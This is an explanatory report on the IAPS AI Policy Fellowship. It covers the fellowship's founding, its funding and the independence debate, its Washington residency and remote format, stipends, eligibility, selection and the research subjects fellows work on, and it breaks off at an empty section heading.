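# The IAPS AI Policy Fellowship: founding, format, stipend and time in Washington, DC

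## How and why IAPS started the fellowship

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank with offices in Washington, DC, and London, runs the AI Policy Fellowship, which offers three months of paid work on AI policy under an experienced mentor. IAPS calls it a "talent development program" in *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* and accepts professionals with or without a technical background. The first round ran in 2024. The fourth begins on 22 February 2027, and applications for it have closed.

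### From a research team to a think tank

IAPS began as a team inside Rethink Priorities, a California research charity founded in 2018 that also studies animal welfare, global health and climate change. In June 2023 the charity's AI governance team had 11 staff and had started most of its lines of work only a few months earlier. Groups of one to three people covered compute governance, China, the safety practices of AI companies, and US regulation. The team kept much of its writing private and favoured short briefings over long reports.

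Compute governance is policy that works through the chips and data centres needed to build and run advanced AI. Its most prominent tool is the export control, a government limit on selling goods abroad. The US imposed such controls on advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. In 2023, team member Erich Grunewald was studying how far those controls kept computing power from Chinese developers, given China's own chip production and the chance of large-scale smuggling. His colleague Onni Aarne was looking at mechanisms inside the chips that might block dangerous uses or let a developer prove claims about its own system. Aarne now leads IAPS's research on compute policy and was a featured mentor for the 2026 fellows.

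Government interest in AI grew faster in 2023 than the team had expected. The team decided to shift some of its effort from AI companies to governments, and to prioritize concrete proposals over broad strategy questions. It also wanted to build its reputation among people important to AI policy who did not yet know its work. Becoming a think tank with its own identity would help with that last goal, although the launch statements include no reason for the change.

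Rethink Priorities announced IAPS in autumn 2023 in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Louise Matsakis's Semafor article *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) dated IAPS's first publications to late September. The announcement described three teams. The AI regulation team worked on US standards and legislation, including how a federal agency for advanced AI should operate. The compute governance team focused on the effects of US export controls and feasible changes to them. The third team covered both international governance and China.

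IAPS launched under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, which means it operated under the established charity's legal status instead of becoming a separate legal body. According to IAPS's *Governance*, Rethink Priorities' operations department handles the think tank's administration, and IAPS answers to the charity's board of directors. This support probably made an international fellowship easier to set up, because IAPS had only about a dozen people and would otherwise have had to work out for itself how to employ fellows in many countries.

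### Why it added a fellowship

IAPS does not appear to have published a founding statement for the fellowship, so readers have to infer its motive from what the organisation wrote about itself before and after. The clearest theme is a concern with the supply of people. In June 2023 the Rethink Priorities team already listed stronger "talent pipelines", the routes by which people enter AI governance work, among its purposes. IAPS used the phrase again in its launch statement, where it gave two ways it meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI: research that ends in concrete recommendations, and better coordination and talent pipelines across the field.

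In its call for the 2024 round, IAPS said it wanted ten people to build "the skills and connections necessary to obtain a longer-term career in AI governance". It expected the most competitive candidates to be early or midway through their careers, and one quality it sought was a willingness to consider staying in the field afterwards. In the version published by On Think Tanks, a website about policy institutes, IAPS introduced itself as "a remote-first think tank of aspiring wonks" who were all having to learn about AI very fast.

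In September 2023, Rethink Priorities made a fuller argument for a related project when it sought a founder for a programme to steer university students towards AI policy careers in the US. It argued that people drawn to technical safety research, and increasingly to governance research, could follow a fairly clear career track, while those who wanted to work in Congress, a federal agency or a Washington think tank had much less guidance. Policymakers, meanwhile, faced hard questions about AI and often lacked expert help. The same reasoning applies to the fellowship, although the student programme was to be separate from Rethink Priorities and IAPS aimed its fellowship at people with some work experience. Rethink Priorities, the parent charity of IAPS, was making this argument about six months before the first fellowship deadline.

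The team had also used the title "Policy Fellow" before. Abi Olvera had been a Policy Fellow there before June 2023, and by then was working as a contractor on a database of AI policy proposals that the US government might adopt. One former fellow is slight evidence of an earlier programme, but it suggests that IAPS was extending something it had already done.

IAPS probably also wanted more help with its own work. In mid-2023 the team faced more demand from decision-makers than its staff could meet, and believed it could manage more people if it found the money. In its 2024 call, IAPS told applicants that fellows would "work on the supervisor's agenda": research assistance, summaries of policy ideas for government agencies, and co-authored briefs and reports. This work trains the fellow and adds to the think tank's output. IAPS still places most fellows inside their supervisor's existing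 work, and says this gives them a fuller experience of the job than a solo project would. It is hard to judge from outside whether a three-month fellow produces more work than staff could do in the time they spend supervising. The fellow may well not, in which case training would have to be the main reason for the fellowship.

Since 2024, IAPS has given the fellowship more prominence when describing itself. It now says that it designed the programme to "cultivate the talent needed" for AI policy to meet the challenges of the most capable models. This explanation focuses on the needs of the field, whereas the 2024 call focused on an individual's career. IAPS's *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* lists cultivating policy talent as one of the organisation's main kinds of work, alongside research and advice to policymakers.

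IAPS has also changed how it describes the fellowship. In 2024 it sought people who wanted to understand and manage "risks from advanced AI systems"; it now refers to "risks and opportunities" and to protecting innovation. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) observed that policy had shifted towards innovation, infrastructure and the spread of AI, so it may have changed the wording partly to suit its audience in Washington. The fellowship's purpose is still to train people for policy jobs.

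### Who pays for it

Most of IAPS's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. It has given more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap* of a session for academics seeking grants. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of that money, and their foundation, Good Ventures, keeps a public record of the grants.

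IAPS received its first grant in January 2024, about two months before the deadline for the first fellowship. Open Philanthropy originally put the grant at $2,916,898, for salaries and other running costs. A revision in July 2024 raised it to $3,011,895, the figure in Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024). According to Good Ventures, IAPS received another $828,049 for the same purposes in April 2024. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records the next grant, $11,510,081 over two years for general support, awarded in April 2025. The three grants total $15.35 million.

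A second donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of evaluators estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator. The fund recommended $183,000 for IAPS in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and $572,000 in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), but $300,000 of the second amount was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Both announcements name Rethink Priorities as the charity that receives the money, so the fiscal sponsorship was still in use in 2025. Tallinn's share is under 5% of the $16.1 million that the two funders have recommended between them. The fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn.

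All of this money supports IAPS as a whole, so the totals don't show the fellowship's own budget. Open Philanthropy's two 2024 grants cover "researcher development", which might include fellows or might mean courses for permanent staff. IAPS says twelve people took part in the first round. At the full rate of $15,000 each, their stipends would total $180,000, not counting flights, hotels and supervisors' time. That is less than 5% of what Open Philanthropy recommended for IAPS in 2024.

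The programme grew much bigger in 2025, the year of the large grant, when IAPS took 29 fellows and added ten staff. If the two-year grant runs from the date of the award, it ends in April 2027, a few weeks before the spring 2027 fellows finish. Rounds after that one probably depend on a renewal, though IAPS may have reserves or other donors, and the grant period may have started after the award date.

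### Criticism of the funding, and the independence policy

About a month after IAPS began publishing, its funding drew public criticism. Matsakis described it as one of several new Washington think tanks, most of them linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good and counts preventing AI catastrophe among its priorities. She traced the funding to Open Philanthropy, which had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Rethink Priorities had received $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance. She also reported, citing one unnamed person, that IAPS was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, a prominent think tank that Open Philanthropy had also funded. Neither organisation answered her request for comment.

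She objected to the groups' shared outlook as much as to their shared funder. She argued that they might disagree on specifics, but they all worried chiefly about AI displacing humans as the most powerful entities on the planet. She thought there were good arguments against making that the main focus of AI policy, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside the "bubble".

The objection is stronger for a training programme than for a report, because the programme sends people into jobs where they may influence policy for years. Some of those jobs are at organisations with the same backers. IAPS lists the AI Futures Project, The Future Society and the research institute RAND among the employers of its former fellows, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for all three in 2025, in the same round as IAPS. The overlap means little for RAND, which is large and old and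 has many other sources of income, but it probably means more for the two smaller organisations.

IAPS already had a policy on intellectual independence when Matsakis wrote. Under the version in IAPS's *Governance*, it takes money only from non-profit foundations and individual donors, and refuses any funding that it believes might compromise its independence. This keeps out money from AI developers and chipmakers with a stake in the rules IAPS studies, which is valuable for a group that writes about export controls. But Matsakis described a different danger, and the policy does not reduce IAPS's dependence on a single philanthropic source, which is about 95% based on the grants above. A funding rule also could not settle the question of outlook, since people can share a view without being paid to hold it.

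IAPS has also changed its funding policy. It stated the ban on for-profit money in its launch statement and again in the 2024 call for fellows. In comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, IAPS (2025) promised only to decline funding "that could compromise the integrity of its research". A later version of the policy drops the ban and names Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, individual donors and allied governments as funders. Under this version, IAPS staff choose research topics and methods and keep editorial control.

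This later version appears to be the current one. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses an AI model to compare entries with their sources, confirmed that list of funders on 30 April 2026. This automated check is weak evidence, since the model may have read a saved copy of the page, but the order of the documents also suggests that the later version is current. By the end of the first fellowship, IAPS had also begun to work for public bodies. It mentions a platform for governments to share knowledge on AI safety policy, which the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had commissioned. The newer policy lists no companies among the funders, so IAPS may have dropped the ban without taking corporate money.

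## The three months: Washington, remote work and supervision

Every round of the fellowship opens with a two-week residency in Washington, DC. For the rest of the three months, fellows work from home or an office on a project supervised by a mentor.

| Round | Full dates | Washington weeks | Length | Where fellows work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 July to 11 October 2024 | 8 to 19 July | 14 weeks | Remote |
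| 2025 | 1 September to 21 November 2025 | 1 to 12 September | 12 weeks | Washington or remote |
| 2026 | 1 June to 21 August 2026 | 1 to 12 June | 12 weeks | Washington or remote |
| Spring 2027 | 22 February to 14 May 2027 | 22 February to 5 March | 12 weeks | Washington, London or remote |

IAPS has always advertised the fellowship as three months long, but the first round lasted 14 weeks and later rounds lasted 12. The residency stayed at two weeks, while project time fell from 12 weeks to 10.

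Shorter rounds are easier to repeat, and IAPS wants to hold them more often. In early 2026 it planned two groups a year of about 30 fellows each, according to its job advert *(Senior) Programs Associate*. That August, IAPS told applicants in another advert, *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, that a group of 30 came to Washington every six months. The actual pace has been slower. Only one round took place in 2026, and the last two gaps between start dates were about nine months each. A six-month cycle would put the next start in late August 2027.

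### The opening residency

In 2024, fellows used the Washington weeks to meet the IAPS team and its partner organisations and to settle on their projects. IAPS has since advertised a fuller programme. Opportunities for Everyone's *Applications are now open for the fully-funded IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2025*, a copy of that year's call, lists a first meeting with the mentor, training on AI systems and policy problems, and workshops where fellows develop their project plans. Fellows also attend roundtables, policy briefings and informal gatherings. IAPS offers the same mix for spring 2027.

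IAPS staff put together a new curriculum for these two weeks. In 2025 they were hiring someone to recruit policymakers and AI experts as speakers, approach people in industry and civil society, and book venues. *(Senior) Programs Associate*, an earlier IAPS advert for the same post, required candidates to be able to plan events for 10 to 120 people. The calls for fellows list the kinds of event but not the guests, so applicants cannot tell in advance how senior the guests will be.

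Fellows who go home to another country after the two-week residency get most of their face-to-face contact with Washington during it. This is probably why IAPS treats attendance as essential and pays for travel and accommodation. In 2024 it would excuse only "certain exceptional candidates". For spring 2027 it can let a fellow start a few weeks late in exceptional circumstances, but that fellow would miss some or all of the residency.

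### The ten weeks of project work

After the residency, fellows work largely on their own but meet weekly with an IAPS manager and with their mentor, who is an expert in the subject. A fellowship coordinator also gives them weekly one-to-one coaching on career plans, project management and productivity. IAPS lists the coaching and the manager's meeting separately, but they may well be the same appointment, since its programme staff both check on projects and give career advice.

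IAPS researchers and policy staff also comment on the projects, for instance at weekly work-in-progress sessions. Fellows present their projects in the last week of the programme. Opportunities for Everyone's *The 2026 Fully-funded IAPS AI Policy Fellowship* describes the same pattern for the previous round.

The coordinator matters most to fellows whose mentors work outside IAPS. IAPS draws mentors from its own staff and from other think tanks, government and industry. In 2024, three of the twelve fellows worked on projects at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The four mentors IAPS features from 2026 include two from outside the organization, Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society and Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND and Oxford.

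Outside mentors let IAPS take more fellows and cover more subjects than its own researchers could supervise, but IAPS has less control over how much attention each fellow gets. Its programme staff therefore manage the relationship with each outside mentor and track the fellow's progress, so a fellow with a busy mentor has someone else to turn to.

This support takes a lot of staff time. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, and the programmes team had four members in August 2026. If they had split the fellows equally, each would have had seven to coach every week, on top of running events and selecting the next group. IAPS hoped to expand the team to about ten people by the end of 2026, but it also planned to double the size of the fellowship and start at least two other programmes. Whether the spring 2027 fellows get as much individual attention will depend partly on that hiring.

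### Washington, London or home

The 2024 fellows all worked remotely after the residency. IAPS called the programme "remote-first" and accepted people from most countries.

In 2025 IAPS added the option of staying in Washington for the full three months, with office space and regular events. It also promised every fellow, remote or not, a support budget for things like attending a conference or meeting their mentor in person. It kept both in 2026.

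For spring 2027, fellows who live in the UK can also work from IAPS's London office, although IAPS warns that it will organise less for them than for the Washington group. In Washington, fellows get a desk, a monitor and daily lunch, and can meet IAPS staff and visiting experts. Fellows at either office receive an extra $3,000.

The Washington office, in Dupont Circle, was new in August 2026 and has 45 seats. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027. Its Washington staff presumably need some of those seats, so a full group would fit only if a fair number of fellows chose London or remote work.

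The think tank GovAI requires much more time in Washington than IAPS does. Fellows in its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* work there in person for all 12 weeks, from 18 January to 9 April 2027. This gives them more time to meet people in US policy, but GovAI can take only people who already have the right to work in the US. IAPS can also take people who cannot move to the US, as long as they can get a visa for the residency. The two programmes overlap by seven weeks, so nobody could do both full-time.

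According to IAPS, fellows on the Washington track say that building relationships with others in the office is one of the most valuable parts of the programme. This is plausible, but the claim appears in material meant to attract applicants, and IAPS gives no survey figures. These fellows had also chosen to work in Washington, so they probably already valued office contact more than most. A comparison with remote fellows, on later jobs for example, would be better evidence of how much remote fellows miss.

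### Who chooses the project

In 2024 the answer was mostly the supervisor, whose agenda the fellows worked on within IAPS's three research areas.

In 2025, IAPS described a more equal arrangement, in which it would set projects "in partnership with each fellow" and their format would depend on the mentor and the coordinator. A fellow might finish an advanced draft of a policy paper, lead an event or presentation, or write several short pieces as policy opportunities arose.

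The 2026 terms are less clear. *AI Policy Fellowship*, IAPS's full call for that round, offered "an independent AI policy project" and repeated the line about partnership. But in a shorter notice on a Rutgers University job board, IAPS invited people to work with an expert on "their portfolio of work", meaning the expert's. An applicant who read only one could have misjudged how much freedom fellows had.

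For spring 2027, IAPS again says that it sets each project in partnership with the fellow, but most fellows join their supervisor's existing work. IAPS will accept only a limited number of independent proposals. Applicants who want to propose their own project can say so in the application, and they need a strong idea, the skills to pursue it independently and a supervisor to support it.

These statements are compatible if the mentor supplies the general subject and the fellow helps choose the specific question. In that case, the practice has probably changed less since 2024 than the wording has.

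Ten weeks is short, so it helps to start from the work of a mentor who already knows what others have written on the subject and which officials might want the result. The drawback is that a fellow may finish with less evidence of their own judgement about what is worth studying. Someone with a fixed topic in mind might do better at GovAI, where fellows explore the field for two weeks and then settle on their own research proposal with advice from their supervisors.

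### The Research and Applied tracks

IAPS has divided the spring 2027 round into two tracks. The Research track is for people who want to produce one substantial piece of policy research. Fellows work out a question with their supervisor in the first weeks, then take the lead on the analysis and writing. The supervisor comments on the research direction, methods and drafts, and the fellow should finish with something publishable.

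The Applied track is for hands-on policy work, which may change with events. IAPS recommends it to researchers who want to move into practical roles, and to people from nearby fields such as government, operations or grant-making who want to turn their skills into AI policy experience. IAPS's examples from earlier rounds include running policy workshops, helping assess grant applications and collaborating on policy memos.

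Fellows were doing applied work before the track existed. In 2026 IAPS already listed organising a 200-person conference and improving the operations of a new organisation among past projects. With the track, applicants can now ask for such work specifically, and IAPS can look for different strengths in the two groups. This should help people who are good at running things but don't want to write a report.

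GovAI had already used the name "Applied Track" for a similar option. Participants in its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* carry out projects other than traditional research, and the track, like IAPS's, welcomes researchers who want to change direction. GovAI lets participants choose their project, while IAPS Applied fellows usually join a supervisor's work.

IAPS introduced its two tracks soon after the 2026 round ended on 21 August. By 8 September, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship 2027 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026) had reproduced the descriptions of both. Applicants who were unsure could express interest in both and let IAPS decide which suited them better. Some fellows may also be able to switch after receiving an offer if a particular project is an unusually good fit.

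### Matching fellows with mentors

After selecting the fellows, IAPS asks them which projects and mentors they prefer, then looks for a suitable mentor among its researchers and outside contacts. The mentor makes the final decision on whether to work with a fellow.

So an offer of a place does not guarantee a particular mentor, or even a particular subject. IAPS does not explain what happens when a mentor declines, though presumably it asks another. Letting mentors decline probably improves supervision, because a mentor who has agreed to take someone on is more likely to make time for them. It also gives fellows a reason to be interested in more than one possible project, especially if they want to work with a well-known expert.

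IAPS expected to finish selecting the spring 2027 fellows by early December 2026, which leaves about eleven weeks for matching before the residency. If most fellows arrive with a mentor and a rough subject, they can spend their weeks in Washington improving a plan instead of looking for one.

### Extensions

The spring 2027 round ends on 14 May by default, but fellows can apply during the programme to stay longer. IAPS says that more than half of its last cohort extended their stay, by 4 to 12 weeks. It does not specify the cohort, which is most likely the 2026 group. The 2025 group was almost the same size, so at least 15 fellows stayed on in either case.

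For those fellows the programme lasted 16 to 24 weeks, with a project phase of 14 to 22 weeks instead of the standard 10. The extra time affects any comparison of the fellowship's output with that of a fixed three-month programme.

The high rate of extensions may mean that ten weeks is too short for many projects, particularly research that must be reviewed and revised before publication. Some fellows may instead want to stay at IAPS while they look for a job, and mentors may be glad to keep someone they have just trained. IAPS gives no breakdown of the reasons.

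An extension of the same length in spring 2027 would end between 11 June and 6 August. Fellows have to apply for an extension and cannot count on getting one. IAPS has not published its criteria or said whether the stipend would continue at the same rate. Fellows with a job or degree to return to would be safer planning a project they can finish by 14 May.

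## Stipend, eligibility and selection

IAPS paid everyone in the first round $15,000. It introduced the grades of Fellow and Senior Fellow in 2025 and raised the pay of both for spring 2027.

| Round | Grade | Stipend | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Single grade | $15,000 | $1,071 |
| 2025 and 2026 | Fellow | $15,000 | $1,250 |
| 2025 and 2026 | Senior Fellow | $22,000 | $1,833 |
| Spring 2027, remote | Fellow | $18,000 | $1,500 |
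| Spring 2027, remote | Senior Fellow | $24,000 | $2,000 |
| Spring 2027, Washington or London | Fellow | $21,000 | $1,750 |
| Spring 2027, Washington or London | Senior Fellow | $27,000 | $2,250 |

Each weekly figure is the stipend divided by the number of weeks in the round. The 2024 round was two weeks longer than the 2025 round, so a Fellow's weekly pay rose by about 17% in 2025 even though the stipend stayed the same. For spring 2027, the basic stipend rose by 20% for Fellows and 9% for Senior Fellows, which narrowed the gap between the grades from $7,000 to $6,000.

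In its 2024 call, IAPS described $15,000 as equivalent to $60,000 a year. By the same method, the basic spring 2027 stipends are equivalent to $72,000 and $96,000 a year. But the fellowship pays for only three months, so someone who resigns from a permanent job has to allow for a gap before the next one. IAPS offers extra money for career transitions "in select cases", but does not publish the amounts or the criteria.

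### How the pay compares with GovAI's

GovAI pays $21,000 for its 12-week winter 2027 fellowship in Washington, the same amount an IAPS Fellow will receive there. GovAI advertises a single rate, while IAPS will pay Senior Fellows $6,000 more.

The two programmes' stipends were much further apart a few months earlier. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* also paid $21,000 for 12 weeks. It started one week after the IAPS round that paid Fellows $15,000 and Senior Fellows $22,000. A junior applicant who chose IAPS over GovAI would have received $6,000 less. IAPS has not explained the increase, but the match with GovAI's rate suggests that it wanted to stop losing people over pay.

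Remote Fellows still get $3,000 less than GovAI's fellows, though many will have lower living costs than they would in Washington. Like IAPS, GovAI helps with travel and provides a desk and weekday lunches in the city. It also invites applicants to get in touch if the pay would prevent them from taking part.

### Benefits and part-time places

In 2024, IAPS covered travel, accommodation and food for the opening residency. The spring 2027 terms do not mention food, so fellows on a tight budget may want to ask whether meals are covered.

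Fellows in spring 2027 also get healthcare benefits and $500 for professional development. The $500 may replace the support budget that IAPS offered in 2025 and 2026 without publishing its size. It would cover a modest conference fee, but probably not a flight to meet a mentor in another country.

Healthcare benefits may depend on where a fellow lives and on the type of contract. In 2024 IAPS promised the benefits required by local labour law to fellows it employed, and distinguished them from people on other contracts. *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship*, a listing by On Think Tanks, classed that year's contract as a consultancy, but it also gave the hours as part-time, which was wrong for most fellows, so its contract label is weak evidence. The contract type can affect tax and insurance, so it is worth confirming before accepting a place.

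Part-time places are rare. IAPS offers them to exceptional candidates with jobs or other commitments and reduces the stipend in proportion, so a half-time Fellow would presumably receive $9,000. GovAI says more specifically that they might go to researchers at Washington think tanks, staff in government offices, and other professionals in the city whose work relates to AI governance.

### Who can apply

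Applicants don't need a technical background or policy experience. IAPS looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. It also expects applicants to know the subjects it works on. Policy or government experience, particularly in the US, helps and may make someone especially well suited to the Applied track.

The 2024 requirements were narrower. IAPS wanted people who could analyse policy research and write clearly in a professional style, with some knowledge of their chosen area, such as semiconductor supply chains or the Chinese government. For spring 2027, strong research and writing skills are an advantage but no longer essential, because some fellows will do work other than research.

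Fellows who want to spend the full three months in Washington must have the right to work in the US from 22 February to 14 May 2027. IAPS does not sponsor work visas for the US or the UK. Remote fellows can work from many countries, but IAPS cannot legally hire in every country. It does not publish a list of the exceptions and asks applicants to email about their own country.

An applicant who lives outside the US and the UK, with no right to work in either, could therefore take part only remotely. If IAPS can hire in their country, they would receive $18,000 or $24,000, without the $3,000 supplement. IAPS would write an invitation letter for the two weeks in Washington, but the fellow would have to obtain the visa.

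IAPS does not specify which visa fellows should use. One possibility is the B-1, a visa for short business visits. According to the State Department's *FACT SHEET* on the B-1, visitors may attend professional conferences and seminars and consult business associates. Travellers with an ESTA, the online authorisation for citizens of countries in the US visa-waiver scheme, may do the same. The residency's workshops and briefings mostly seem to fit these categories.

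The stipend makes it less clear whether a B-1 visa is suitable. A B-1 visitor may accept reimbursement of reasonable travel and living expenses from a US source, but may not receive a US salary for services connected with their activities in the country. The fellowship begins with the two-week residency, which accounts for $3,000 of the stipend at the basic Fellow rate. Whether that counts as a US salary may depend on the contract and on what the fellow does in Washington. The State Department tells travellers to apply for a more suitable visa if its guidance does not clearly cover their plans, so a fellow should raise the question with IAPS and the US consulate before booking anything.

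Some applicants may be unable to get a visa. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*, updated on 1 September 2026, a court had struck down a freeze on immigrant visas for 75 countries, but a broader travel ban remained in force. The freeze applied to people moving to the US permanently, so the travel ban matters more for a two-week visit. The Rio Times' *US Entry Ban on Mali Explained* (2026) reports that the US suspended entry for Malian nationals, with some exceptions, on 1 January 2026. An invitation letter would not exempt a Malian fellow from the ban, and IAPS has not said whether it would accept someone who could not enter the country.

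GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* is an alternative for people in this position. It pays £12,000, and GovAI can sponsor three-month work visas for it. Fellows have to work in person in London.

### How senior the fellows are

Most of the 2024 fellows were in the early or middle stages of their careers, as IAPS had expected. The group included a recent Brown University graduate and a Harvard master's student, as well as a former Los Angeles policy director for cybersecurity and a doctoral student who had spent over a decade as a US government foreign affairs analyst.

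The 2026 group is too experienced to be described as "early-career". Of the 28 people IAPS lists, 10 are Senior Fellows. Yvette Bourcicot had been Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the Army for Manpower and Reserve Affairs, where her teams developed personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, had led its work on an AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted. The group also included a retired lieutenant colonel and a diplomat with ten years in the British Foreign Office.

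The other 18 were Fellows, and ten of them were studying for a degree. Randy Chang was in his second year at the University of North Carolina, while others were taking master's degrees, doctorates or a law degree. Fellow was the lower grade, but some Fellows already had professional experience. Tom Steer, a master's student at Yale, had worked for the UK government for six years, and Matteo Bulloni had a doctorate and had led a research unit in an EU-funded consortium.

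IAPS does not publish the dividing line between the grades, which could make a $6,000 difference to someone with six or seven years' experience. Seniority in another field seems to count, since the Senior Fellows include a Marine Corps pilot and a professor of public administration.

Several fellows also had experience in AI policy. Ben Carroll was working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the Foreign Office diplomat had just completed a GovAI fellowship. Many of these fellows could be called mid-career, but no single label covers both Chang and Bourcicot. On Think Tanks summarizes the fellows better in its copy of the 2026 call, where it describes them as people who know either their own subject or IAPS's policy priorities well, or in some cases both.

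This range probably helps the students, who can meet people with long experience of government during the residency. It also makes the programme harder to design, because an introductory session on how Washington works would teach a former Army official little. IAPS sets pay by grade but does not say how far it adapts the training.

### From application to offer

For the 2024 round, IAPS judged applications mainly on written answers with names removed, and asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on them. It did not accept cover letters or photographs, and its staff declined requests to meet applicants during the process. Candidates with good answers went on to further stages, which the call for applications did not describe.

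The first form for spring 2027 was much shorter. Ogar gave the deadline as 27 September 2026 and said the form took about 45 minutes. Applicants gave their work history, ranked the AI policy issues that motivated them, and wrote up to 300 words on a research interest and up to 200 on their career goals. They also wrote a short reply to a policy conversation. The last 15 minutes were a timed test of logic and reasoning.

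IAPS planned to respond by mid-October. Applicants who advanced would then do a written task and a short recorded interview, followed by a live interview in November and a decision by early December.

The volume of applications probably explains the shorter form. Reading 5,600 applications for ten minutes each would take more than 900 hours, about half a working year for one person. A timed test is much quicker to mark, and IAPS can give its longer written task only to people who pass the first stage. However, a slow but careful thinker may do badly on the test and never reach the written task.

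IAPS does not mention anonymous marking in its spring 2027 terms. Staff may still read the first answers without names, but a recorded interview shows them who the candidate is. They need evidence of experience to choose between the two grades, and employment history provides it, but it can also favour people from well-known employers. Anonymous answers offered better protection against that bias.

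GovAI uses a similar sequence for its winter fellowship in Washington: a written application, an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes, a work test, and an interview with reference checks. It pays candidates for the work test, while IAPS mentions no payment for its written task. GovAI planned to announce its decisions in October, before the final IAPS interviews, so applicants to both might have had to accept or decline a GovAI offer before knowing whether IAPS would make one.

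### Applicants and places

The fellowship grew from 12 people in 2024, two more than planned, to 29 in 2025 and 28 in 2026. IAPS chose the 2025 group from over 5,600 applicants. If IAPS fills all 45 places in spring 2027 with the same mix of grades as in 2026, basic stipends would total about $900,000, compared with $490,000 for the 2026 group if everyone worked full-time.

IAPS accepted about 0.5% of applicants in 2025. It has not published the number of applicants for the other rounds, so outsiders cannot tell whether demand has grown. If 5,600 people applied again for 45 places, the acceptance rate would rise to 0.8%.

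Even that would be low for the field. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week AI safety fellowship in London, says programmes like its own accept between 1% and 5% of applicants, and that it accepts about 3%. Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025*, for writers and researchers on technology and democracy, had nine places and more than 800 applications, an acceptance rate of about 1.1%.

The number of applications shows that many people want paid, flexible work in AI policy. But the IAPS programme would attract many applicants whatever its quality, because it is fully funded, allows remote work from many countries and requires no particular background. Websites that advertise scholarships to a general audience also copy the call. One of them, Opportunity Desk, where Ogar's notice appeared, has more than 100,000 email subscribers. By contrast, Pivotal's fellows must work in London, and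 its applicants fill in an extra section for each mentor they choose, which probably discourages people with only a passing interest.

The overall acceptance rate therefore exaggerates the difficulty for a strong candidate. If one in ten of the 2025 applicants had been a serious contender, the 29 fellows would have come from a pool of 560, an acceptance rate of about 5%. IAPS has not published the true share. Pivotal Research advises people with a plausible fit not to let low acceptance rates decide whether they apply, which seems sensible for a 45-minute form.

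A low acceptance rate is also poor evidence that the fellowship teaches people much. With so many applicants, IAPS can choose people who would probably have done well without the fellowship. A fairer test would compare the share of fellows working in AI policy a year or two later with the share among applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. IAPS must have the names needed for this comparison, but does not appear to have published one.

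## What fellows work on and where they go next

In 2024, IAPS offered fellows three subjects: compute governance, US policy and standards, and international governance, which included China and European standard-setting. The 2025 call, as reproduced by NoticeBard, listed more subjects and put the national security implications of AI first. The others included government procurement, export controls, hardware-enabled mechanisms, evaluations of AI models, geopolitics and the policy of particular jurisdictions. Fellows could also study whether AI models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opportunities for Africans gives the same list in its copy of the 2026 call. For spring 2027, IAPS names chip export controls, verification technology and AI-enabled cyberattacks as key fields.

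Fellows' work has changed less than these lists suggest. In the first round, Christian Chung was already working on federal procurement, Jamie Bernardi on cyber defence and Vinay Hiremath on ways to verify how people use AI. The move towards national security is clearer in the choice of fellows. At least nine of the 28 people on IAPS's 2026 list had worked on defence or national security, including an engineer on national security satellites and a former investor at In-Q-Tel, the venture capital partner of the US national security community.

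### The questions behind the subjects

A fellow in compute policy might study how US officials could use hardware-enabled mechanisms to locate AI chips after they are sold. Onni Aarne, the mentor for this subject, was already studying these mechanisms in 2023. He has since moved into protecting AI models from tampering and preventing extreme concentrations of power, so his fellows don't have to work on chips.

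Mauricio Baker supervises work on verification. If two governments agreed to limit the training of very capable models, each would need a way to check that the other was using its chips as agreed, preferably without seeing secret code or data. Chung and another 2024 fellow, Romeo Dean, studied how far major powers could monitor each other's AI development and what the geopolitical effects might be.

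National security covers a wider range of questions. A fellow studying cyberattacks might ask which defenders should get early access to a model good at finding software flaws. Another studying procurement might ask what a federal agency should require before it buys an AI system. A fellow studying biological weapons might look for better tests of what models can do, because models now score too highly on many existing tests for the results to be very informative. The featured mentor in national security, IAPS director Amanda El-Dakhakhni, has worked in the Senate, a US Attorney's Office and the White House, and has advised companies including Uber.

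Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society supervises work on international governance. A typical question is which countries should join an international body on AI safety, and with what rights. She also organises conferences and workshops, and in 2024 she supervised Tereza Zoumpalova's work on consulting civil society before the AI summit in Paris.

### From research question to publication

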